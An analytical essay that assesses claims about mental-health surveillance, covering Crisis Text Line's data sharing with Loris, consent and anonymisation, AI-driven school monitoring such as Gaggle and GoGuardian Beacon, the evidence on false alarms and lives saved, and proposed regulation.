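Crisis Text Line said in its announcement, *An Update on Data Privacy, Our Community and Our Service*, that it had asked Loris to delete the data. Dena Trujillo, the current chief executive, made a stronger claim in *Response From Crisis Text Line* (Trujillo, 2025), writing that the organisation cut all ties in 2022 and required Loris to return or delete what it had accessed. She added that Crisis Text Line had made no money from the relationship.

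Neither statement mentions the models that Loris had already trained. Deleting a transcript doesn't remove what a model has learned from it. To do that, a company has to delete the model or retrain it without the transcript. Loris may have since replaced its early models, but it is unclear whether it still had any of them when it was sold. Contentsquare, a digital analytics firm, completed its purchase of Loris in October 2025 and now sells a product "powered by Loris" (Contentsquare, 2025).

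Crisis Text Line (2025) announced that it was taking over Aquí Estoy, a non-profit that works in 20 Spanish-speaking countries. In August 2026 it bought Aselo, the software that 25 helplines in 19 countries use to manage their calls and messages. It now owns the software that handles other helplines' conversations, as well as its own archive.

### Did texters agree, and was it illegal?

Oberhaus is right about the main facts, but he places the sharing in the early pandemic. It had begun two years earlier and was ending by then. He also told SecureTalk that nobody who contacted the service "agreed to that or even knew that it was happening".

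Texters did formally agree to the data sharing. They received a link to the terms of service at the start of a conversation, and the terms in force from December 2016 gave Crisis Text Line broad control of the data for any purpose, as Reierson notes. But Oberhaus is almost certainly right that they didn't know about the sharing. The organisation says that its relationship with Loris was always public, but a frightened teenager is unlikely to have read a press release about a start-up. The data probably even included messages sent while the website still promised no commercial use, because Loris was advertising a large body of conversations within two months of getting its licence.

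He also claims that a psychiatrist who did the same would lose their licence or be in jail, which is too strong. HIPAA makes it a crime, punishable by prison, for those it covers to knowingly sell identifiable patient records without permission. But it doesn't restrict records once the provider has removed eighteen listed kinds of identifier or an expert has certified that the risk of identifying a patient is very small. A psychiatrist who met either standard could give the records to a software company without breaking HIPAA, though a licensing board might still object. The comparison therefore depends on how well identifying details were removed from the shared data.

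Crisis Text Line almost certainly didn't have to meet the standard. HIPAA covers health-care providers who exchange certain data electronically with insurers, mostly to get paid, and the service is free and doesn't bill insurers. According to its *Privacy Policy* (2026), the organisation is also exempt, as a non-profit, from the main federal law on children's online privacy. Federal law can protect what a teenager tells a therapist about suicidal thoughts but not what the same teenager tells a crisis line. Oberhaus is right about that difference, though he exaggerates the penalty.

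Justin Beals, who interviewed Oberhaus, called the affair a "major privacy breach". In computer security a breach usually means unauthorised access to data. Here the people in charge of the data authorised the sharing and wrote a contract for it, so the word fits only in the sense of a breach of trust. That affects the remedy, because encryption and access controls keep thieves out but don't prevent a board from deciding to share data.

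### Accepting terms in a crisis

Trujillo defends the consent process on the grounds that every texter gets the link, that the policy now opens with a plain-language summary, and that anyone can have a conversation deleted by texting DELETE. Few of the other participants think a link is enough. "A ToS [terms of service] is not consent," boyd writes, and she says she advised everyone involved to assume that no one would read the terms. Gunther Eysenbach, who edits the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, agrees in *Crisis Text Line and Loris.ai Controversy Highlights the Complexity of Informed Consent* (Eysenbach, 2025) that offering terms of service doesn't necessarily amount to informed consent.

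Reierson's commentary attacked a 2019 paper the journal had published on how Crisis Text Line shared data with academics. In *Authors' Reply*, Pisani, Gallo and colleagues concede that the terms could have been simpler. They rely instead on the university ethics boards that had to review each research project. That is a reasonable answer for research, but no such board had to approve the licence to Loris. Reierson also points out that many texters are minors, for whom research rules are stricter, and that half of every conversation belongs to a volunteer. Trujillo replies that volunteers accepted a policy disclosing that the organisation might share anonymised data with researchers, but Loris was not a researcher.

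A better defence is that texters are in an emergency. Doctors treat unconscious patients without asking, and boyd argues that it would have been unethical not to use old conversations to train volunteers and improve the triage, since this helps the next person in danger. She is probably right about the triage, which could not exist without earlier texters' messages. Making someone in danger consider a data policy first might also take time they don't have.

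But an emergency justifies only what is needed to respond to it, and developing customer-service software wasn't urgent. Crisis Text Line could have asked texters a few days later for permission to share their data. It already sends them an optional survey after the conversation, and under its current policy it may ask their permission before publishing anonymised comments from that survey. The same policy lets it share anonymised data with third parties "for any reason" without asking. Asking would have produced a smaller and less representative set of conversations, which is a real drawback when building a triage system but a poor reason to skip consent for a commercial product.

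### Whether removing names is enough

Crisis Text Line's scrubbing software removes names, addresses, city names, postcodes, phone numbers, social media handles and other identifying details. The organisation says it deliberately removes too much rather than too little. Partners could work with the scrubbed data only in secure environments that Crisis Text Line controlled.

A conversation can identify someone without containing any of those details. A girl might write that she is the only girl on her school's wrestling team, that her twin died last spring and that her father coaches the team. The software would find nothing on its list to remove, but many people in her town would recognize her. Oberhaus told SecureTalk that it is "shocking how easy" it can be to identify people from data that looks harmless. boyd writes that she knew re-identification was possible, which is why the contracts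 with researchers forbade it and limited what they could see. She says the agreement with Loris followed the same model.

"Anonymised" therefore meant something closer to "hard to identify, and the recipient has promised not to try". That may be adequate protection when only a few known people have access. Neither Reierson nor Oberhaus, in his interview, cites a case of anyone recognising a texter from the Loris data. But the promise of anonymity was stronger than this, and the outside support for it was weak.

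Crisis Text Line cited two endorsements. One came from the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group that had called it a "model steward of personal data" in 2018. EPIC (2022) answered that it had based those words on a discussion about sharing data with academics, not on a technical review, and that nobody had told it about Loris. The other was the 2019 paper. Reierson lists ties to Crisis Text Line for twelve of its thirteen authors, as staff or unpaid advisers, including the two ties that the paper had declared. The authors replied that unpaid advice was no conflict of interest and that an appendix had named the ethics committee. The journal found no intent to deceive, but disagreed with them about disclosure and amended the conflicts statement in a *Correction* (2024).

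Anonymisation also has a drawback for texters, because Crisis Text Line keeps anonymised data indefinitely and says that it cannot take back what it has already shared. A texter who sends DELETE after her messages have been shared cannot remove them from a partner's copy.

### Using a cry for help to build a product

EPIC objects to extracting commercial value from people's most vulnerable moments, and holds that no scrubbing technique or wording in the terms can make this acceptable. WIRED's *The Real Harm of Crisis Text Line's Data Sharing* asks whether you would keep texting if the first reply had said that the conversation would help a for-profit subsidiary build a customer-support tool.

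boyd had hoped for something better than a source of cash. If Loris could teach many more people the skills that volunteers learn, she thought, fewer people might need a crisis line. Other board members saw a way to pay for the service, and the need was real: large technology companies were sending it their users in crisis, often without contributing money. She voted for Loris and now writes that, knowing what she knows today, she would not have.

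Her argument works better for the training than for the transcripts. Crisis Text Line could have licensed its course, which was its own work, and left out the texters' words. The course alone would have been less valuable, but Crisis Text Line had a much clearer right to sell it. Instead, it gave up the trust and, by Trujillo's account, got no money in return.

Eysenbach is less absolute than EPIC. He notes that hospitals and research centres also look for ways to commercialise their data, and he expects such arrangements to become more common. He suggests that Crisis Text Line's "cardinal mistake" was to promise never to share data with companies and then to assume that people who accepted the use of their data for research would also accept its commercial use. According to Pisani and colleagues, the advisers who might have warned Crisis Text Line did not know about Loris.

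Research and commerce are not clearly separated either. Reierson found that one of the academic projects that used the conversations mentioned customer service as a possible application. *Text Psychometrics*, a more recent study, trained models to distinguish texters with suicidal thoughts from those for whom the service had called emergency responders. It suggests that such models, once validated, could be used where there is no counsellor, such as on social media. A texter's words could then help to monitor people who never asked for help, with no company involved until the last step.

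Critics most fear that people will stop texting the line. There is no sign of a collapse so far, since the American total rose from nearly 10 million conversations in Trujillo's reply, published in January 2025, to over 12 million in August 2026. Those totals don't include people who thought of texting and decided against it. Still, the affair is one of the clearest examples of what Oberhaus calls the psychiatric surveillance economy, because a company wanted the conversations for a purpose that had nothing to do with anyone's mental health. The 2026 policy would still permit a similar arrangement.

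### Stolen therapy records

Oberhaus also told SecureTalk about leaks of very personal information "onto the dark web", but didn't say which leaks he meant. He may well have meant the one at Vastaamo, a Finnish chain of psychotherapy clinics. A hacker stole its patients' records and in 2020 tried to extort money from the company, then from the patients, and published some of their therapists' notes.

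That was an ordinary data breach. The records included names, the harm to patients was immediate and visible, and better security could have prevented the breach. Crisis Text Line's security may have worked exactly as intended, but the conversations still went to a company that most texters had probably never heard of.

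## Monitoring in schools and the limits Oberhaus proposes

Since the pandemic, nearly every American schoolchild has had a laptop or tablet from school, and on many of these devices software scans the child's writing for signs of suicide risk. NextDraft's *Talking Out of School* quotes industry estimates that close to half of the country's schoolchildren are monitored this way. Adults can avoid Facebook's scanning by not posting, but pupils have to do schoolwork on the school's device. Bryan and Lurye (2025) report in *‘Why does my boyfriend hit me?’* that when Tim Reiland asked the school district in Owasso, Oklahoma, whether his daughter could bring her own laptop instead, it refused.

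### From a pupil's screen to the police

Federal law requires schools to filter what pupils can see online. Monitoring software goes further by looking for worrying words in what pupils write and search for, and giving the school the pupil's name. In *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth*, O'Daffer, Liu and Bloss (2025) examined the websites of 14 companies that sell this software. Twelve monitor pupils around the clock, and ten use AI to flag them. Only six mention a human team that reviews the flags.

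Gaggle, one of the largest, covers about 6 million students in some 1,500 districts. Bryan and Lurye describe how its alerts work:

1. The software scans what a pupil writes or searches for on a school device at any hour, and on a personal device whenever the pupil is logged in to a school account.
2. If it finds a possible sign of self-harm, bullying or violence, it sends a screenshot to Gaggle's reviewers.
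3. If they think the problem may be serious, they alert the school, and if the danger seems imminent they phone school officials.
4. In rare cases where nobody answers, Gaggle may ask the police for a welfare check.

Some districts rely on the police more directly. In Baltimore, officers responded to alerts from a rival product, GoGuardian Beacon, when school staff were unavailable, according to the Philadelphia broadcaster WHYY.

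Oberhaus mentioned a recent New York Times story to SecureTalk, almost certainly *Spying on Student Devices, Schools Aim to Intercept Self-Harm Before It Happens* (2024). It opens with two police visits in the middle of the night. In Neosho, Missouri, 16-year-old Madi had used her school Chromebook to tell a friend that she planned to end her life. An alert went to the school's head counsellor, who contacted the police, and an officer woke Madi's mother. They found that Madi had already begun an attempt and rushed her to hospital. In Connecticut, three officers had a 17-year-old's parents wake her so that they could question her about something she had typed, which came from a poem she had written years earlier. Her mother called the visit "one of the worst experiences of her life".

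### False alarms and exposed files

The best count of false alarms comes from Lawrence, Kansas, where the Associated Press obtained the school district's records. Lurye (2025) reports in *Schools are using AI to spy on students* that Gaggle sent the district more than 1,200 alerts in ten months. Officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be nonissues, including more than 200 set off by homework. One student said Gaggle had flagged her for editing a friend's college essay because it contained the words "mental health".

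By the officials' count, a third of alerts pointed to something real, but this included problems of any kind and doesn't show how many of these pupils would have hurt themselves. It therefore can't be compared directly with the fractions of a per cent typical of suicide prediction. In Vancouver, Washington, Gaggle flagged nearly 2,200 students in a year, about 10% of the district. A counsellor there said the software was good at catching suicide and self-harm, but that students "find a workaround once they know they are getting flagged".

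An alert can put a child in hospital or in police custody. In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 alerts over four years led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations, about one for every seven alerts. Some of those children may have been in real danger, but the figures don't show how many. Gaggle also looks for threats to other people. In Tennessee it flagged a 13-year-old's offensive joke about killing Mexicans, and the police arrested her the same morning. According to her parents' lawsuit, officers strip-searched her and kept her from her parents until the next day. Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, said the school should have treated the joke as a "teachable moment".

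Reporters accidentally discovered a security failure when they asked Vancouver's school district what kinds of writing Gaggle flagged. The district sent them links to almost 3,500 student documents, which included names and weren't protected by a password. In at least six, pupils had written about being gay or transgender or struggling with their gender, so the alerts may have outed them to staff. Gaggle now requires a login after 72 hours. It allows access without one until then because staff often receive alerts on their phones at night and need to open them quickly. Durham, North Carolina, stopped using Gaggle in 2023 after its school board heard that an alert had outed a student to an unsupportive family.

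### Counting the lives saved

Gaggle claims to have saved 5,790 students' lives between 2018 and 2023. The digital-rights group EFF says this figure rests on "shaky metrics" that the company designed itself. In September 2025, GoGuardian (2025) announced that Beacon had "prevented an estimated 18,623 students from physical harm". According to a footnote, 18,623 is the number of students Beacon's alerts had identified as at risk. The claim would be true only if all of them would otherwise have come to harm and every intervention had worked.

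*A National Evaluation of GoGuardian Beacon and Youth Suicide Trends*, a 2025 preprint, is better evidence for GoGuardian. It compares 65 counties where schools used Beacon steadily with 1,236 where they did not. Youth suicide rates in the two groups were similar before the pandemic, but in 2021 and 2022 the average rate was 26.4% lower in the Beacon counties. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for the counties' populations and regions.

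This is the strongest evidence so far that monitoring might save lives, and a fall of that size would matter a great deal. However, districts that paid for Beacon may also have hired counsellors or started other programmes, and county figures can't show whether the software had flagged any of the children concerned. According to the preprint, "causal inferences are limited". GoGuardian (2025) also wrote "We analyzed" in its summary of the analysis, which suggests that the company was involved.

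GoGuardian's success story from Neosho is weaker evidence. The district once had a youth suicide rate 30 times the national average, then had no suicides in the four years after it adopted Beacon alongside community programmes. A few deaths close together can produce an extreme rate in a small district, and the rate would probably have fallen anyway. The American Academy of Pediatrics' *Monitoring Software for Suicide Risk in Schools* calls the technology promising but says there is too little data on how well it identifies students at risk.

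### "It might save one life"

Oberhaus complained to TWiT that questioning these systems can sound like advocating children's deaths. He accepts that "it might save one life" is a moral argument that many people find convincing. But he doesn't think it justifies forcing everyone to take part, because nobody knows whether the child would have survived without the monitoring. He compared the reasoning to the politician's fallacy: we must do something, this is something, therefore we must do this. He told SecureTalk that monitoring people for their own good is among the "most nefarious roads" to a loss of liberty because it is hard to argue against.

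Almost any safety measure might save one life, so the slogan doesn't help a school choose between measures. Vancouver's latest contract with Gaggle cost $328,036 for three years, about the price of one extra counsellor, and a counsellor might also save a life. RAND's *Schools Let AI Spy on Kids with Hopes of Preventing Suicide* (2024) explains that schools turn to software partly because money and mental-health staff are scarce. But someone still has to answer the alerts, and Benjamin Boudreaux, who co-wrote an earlier RAND study, told Bryan and Lurye that more alerts won't improve suicide prevention where there are too few counsellors.

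Madi's case is a strong argument for monitoring by schools. Her mother was asleep and did not know what was happening, and the alert brought someone to her door during the attempt. Adults also routinely overrule children to keep them safe. Patterson argues that a school will be held liable if a pupil makes a threat on its computers, and that unmonitored devices are like a playground without fences. O'Daffer and colleagues cite research suggesting that most parents and teachers support monitoring for risks of harm, while students are divided. One middle-school pupil near Seattle, a possible victim of trafficking, used Gaggle to ask for help, knowing that staff would read the messages.

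Gaggle had flagged the daughter of Dacia Foster, a Vancouver parent, over a short story. Foster worried about privacy but added, "I would like to avoid a school shooting or suicide." Other parents want the software removed. The National Parents Union's *Sound the Alarm* (2026) urges families to demand counsellors instead of cameras and to call for bans on high-risk surveillance.

The schools' reply is a convincing defence of alerting a trusted adult when a child describes a plan to die, but a much less convincing defence of refusing an opt-out or reading everything a teenager writes at home. Reiland's daughter Zoe stopped searching for anything personal on her Chromebook, including questions about her period. The legal scholar Citron (2024) argues that such self-censorship is even more likely among disabled and LGBTQ+ students, who fear judgement. Pupils whose only computer comes from school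 are monitored most.

Oberhaus told SecureTalk that such software is also spreading to offices, prisons and courthouses, but he offered no evidence for this. He named no employer, prison or court, and the story he had just cited is about schools. The claim is plausible for offices, where the employer also owns the computer.

### Holding software to a psychiatrist's standards

Oberhaus does not call for a ban on these tools. He told TWiT that he wouldn't tell people to stop using a chatbot, just as he wouldn't tell them to stop taking pills from their psychiatrist. Earlier in the same interview, however, he said that "we shouldn't be using AI in psychiatry, writ large", which is hard to reconcile with this. His general test is that these tools must meet the standards that bind a psychiatrist "or else they cannot be deployed". A psychiatrist has to explain a recommendation, and a patient who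 disagrees can see somebody else. If few current products could pass, the test would amount to a temporary ban on the rest. Drayson lists the more specific limits in Oberhaus's book, which would affect the four cases differently.

**Explainable algorithms** would have to show why they flagged someone. Gaggle's screenshots already do some of this, since a counsellor can see that the worrying text is a poem. This requirement would have changed more at Facebook, which hasn't disclosed how its reviewers decide to call the police. Mindstrong could have told a patient that she was typing slowly, but not why that mattered. EU data-protection law gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of significant decisions that software makes alone, though having a human reviewer can exempt a system. US federal law has no general equivalent.

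**Open data** would force companies to publish their error rates, which Facebook and the school vendors don't disclose. It can't safely include the messages themselves, as the Vancouver leak showed. Public-records laws can apply to a school district, which is how the Associated Press got the Lawrence figures, but they don't apply to Meta. Districts can still resist disclosure. In *School Surveillance Systems Threaten Student Privacy, New Knight Institute Lawsuit Alleges*, the Knight First Amendment Institute describes suing for information on how one district monitors laptops.

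**Public registries** would list which systems an institution uses and for what. They would have helped in Durham, where a teacher promised students confidentiality without knowing that the school was testing Gaggle. The EU's AI Act provides for a public database of high-risk systems. Its list of high-risk uses in education includes admissions, grading and detecting cheating, but does not mention suicide alerts. US federal agencies publish inventories of their AI, but no federal rule requires school districts to publish them.

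**Accountability laws** would settle who is responsible for harm. In the Tennessee case, the parents sued the school system, while Gaggle said the school had misused its product. Students in Lawrence sued their district in 2025 over what they call unconstitutional surveillance. Constitutional claims work against public schools but generally not against private companies such as Meta, which the Constitution doesn't bind in the same way.

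**Privacy and security commitments** would have made the most difference to the pupils in Vancouver and to Crisis Text Line, if in the latter case they had barred commercial reuse of its conversations. O'Daffer and colleagues note that federal education law lets schools give identifiable student records to contractors that do the school's work. Hurkadli and Stewart argue in *As surveillance grows, student privacy protections lag* that policy has not kept up with classroom surveillance. In 2025, Utah passed a narrower law that limits companies' ability to sell or share what users tell mental-health chatbots.

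**Clinical trials before release** would have changed Mindstrong's history most, because the company sold its alarm before showing that it worked. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software intended to diagnose or treat a disease, but not software that only promotes general wellness, so regulation depends heavily on how a company describes its product. Oberhaus was shocked that people could download the therapy chatbot Woebot while it was going through an FDA trial. During the pandemic the agency also let some psychiatric apps skip the usual review, an exception that ended in 2023. When its advisers met in November 2025 to discuss generative AI for mental health, it had not authorised any such device. Schools can buy monitoring software that has not been through a clinical trial.

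### Laws that go further, and laws that require monitoring

Since February 2025 the EU's AI Act has banned software that infers people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. According to the European Commission's guidelines, the medical exception doesn't cover detecting burnout or depression at work. Oberhaus would probably welcome the ban, since he told SecureTalk that emotion recognition doesn't work. But the ban covers only inferences from biometric data, such as faces, voices or the rhythm of typing. According to the guidelines, it doesn't cover analysing the content of written text. A European school therefore couldn't use a Mindstrong-style keystroke monitor to infer pupils' moods, but the ban wouldn't stop it from scanning their essays as Gaggle does.

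Illinois banned AI therapy in August 2025 and forbade licensed therapists to use AI to detect clients' emotions or mental states. That year, Nevada barred public schools from using AI to do the mental-health work of counsellors and psychologists. It is unclear whether Nevada's ban covers an alert that a counsellor then reviews.

By contrast, laws on companion chatbots require companies to watch for signs of suicide in private conversations, though not to alert the police. New York's, in force since November 2025, requires a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to crisis services. California's, in force since January 2026, also requires such referrals and lets injured users sue. From July 2027, companies in California must report how many referrals they made. Like Facebook's counts of welfare checks, that figure won't show whether anyone was helped.

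### Unsound categories and slow trials

Oberhaus's general test is hard to reconcile with his own criticism of psychiatry. If psychiatrists can't agree on what depression is, software could pass the test by explaining a diagnosis as clearly as they do, even if the diagnosis is unsound.

This objection doesn't apply to other parts of the standard. Confidentiality and legal responsibility protect a patient whether or not the diagnosis is sound, and a trial can measure outcomes that don't depend on the diagnosis, such as hospital treatment for self-harm. Medicine often relies on trials in this way already. Doctors prescribe antidepressants without an agreed explanation of how they work, because trials have shown benefits. Requiring trials is therefore probably the most important of the limits he proposes, and explanations matter less than he suggests.

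But trials are expensive and take years, and people need care now. Woebot closed its app at the end of June 2025, a few weeks after Oberhaus discussed it on TWiT, and its founder largely blamed the cost and difficulty of getting FDA authorisation. ChatGPT, which many people use for the same purpose, did not need that authorisation. Strict rules for declared medical products could lead people to use products that nobody has tested as therapy.

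Oberhaus answers that nobody has shown these tools to be "better than nothing". That claim was already too strong for chatbots when he made it. He himself described a study of about 50 students in which a chatbot did better than a government pamphlet, and in March 2025 Dartmouth researchers had published a randomised trial in which users of their chatbot, Therabot, improved more than people on a waiting list. His claim is much more convincing for school monitoring, where the best evidence is one county-level comparison and a false alarm can leave a child worse off than no alarm.

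A state could also test monitoring without withholding it from every school, by choosing at random which districts get the software this year and which get it next year. If one student in 10,000 dies by suicide each year, a trial with an 80% chance of detecting a 26% fall in that rate would need about two million students in each group for a year, and somewhat more because whole districts would be assigned together. For comparison, Gaggle alone already monitors six million students.
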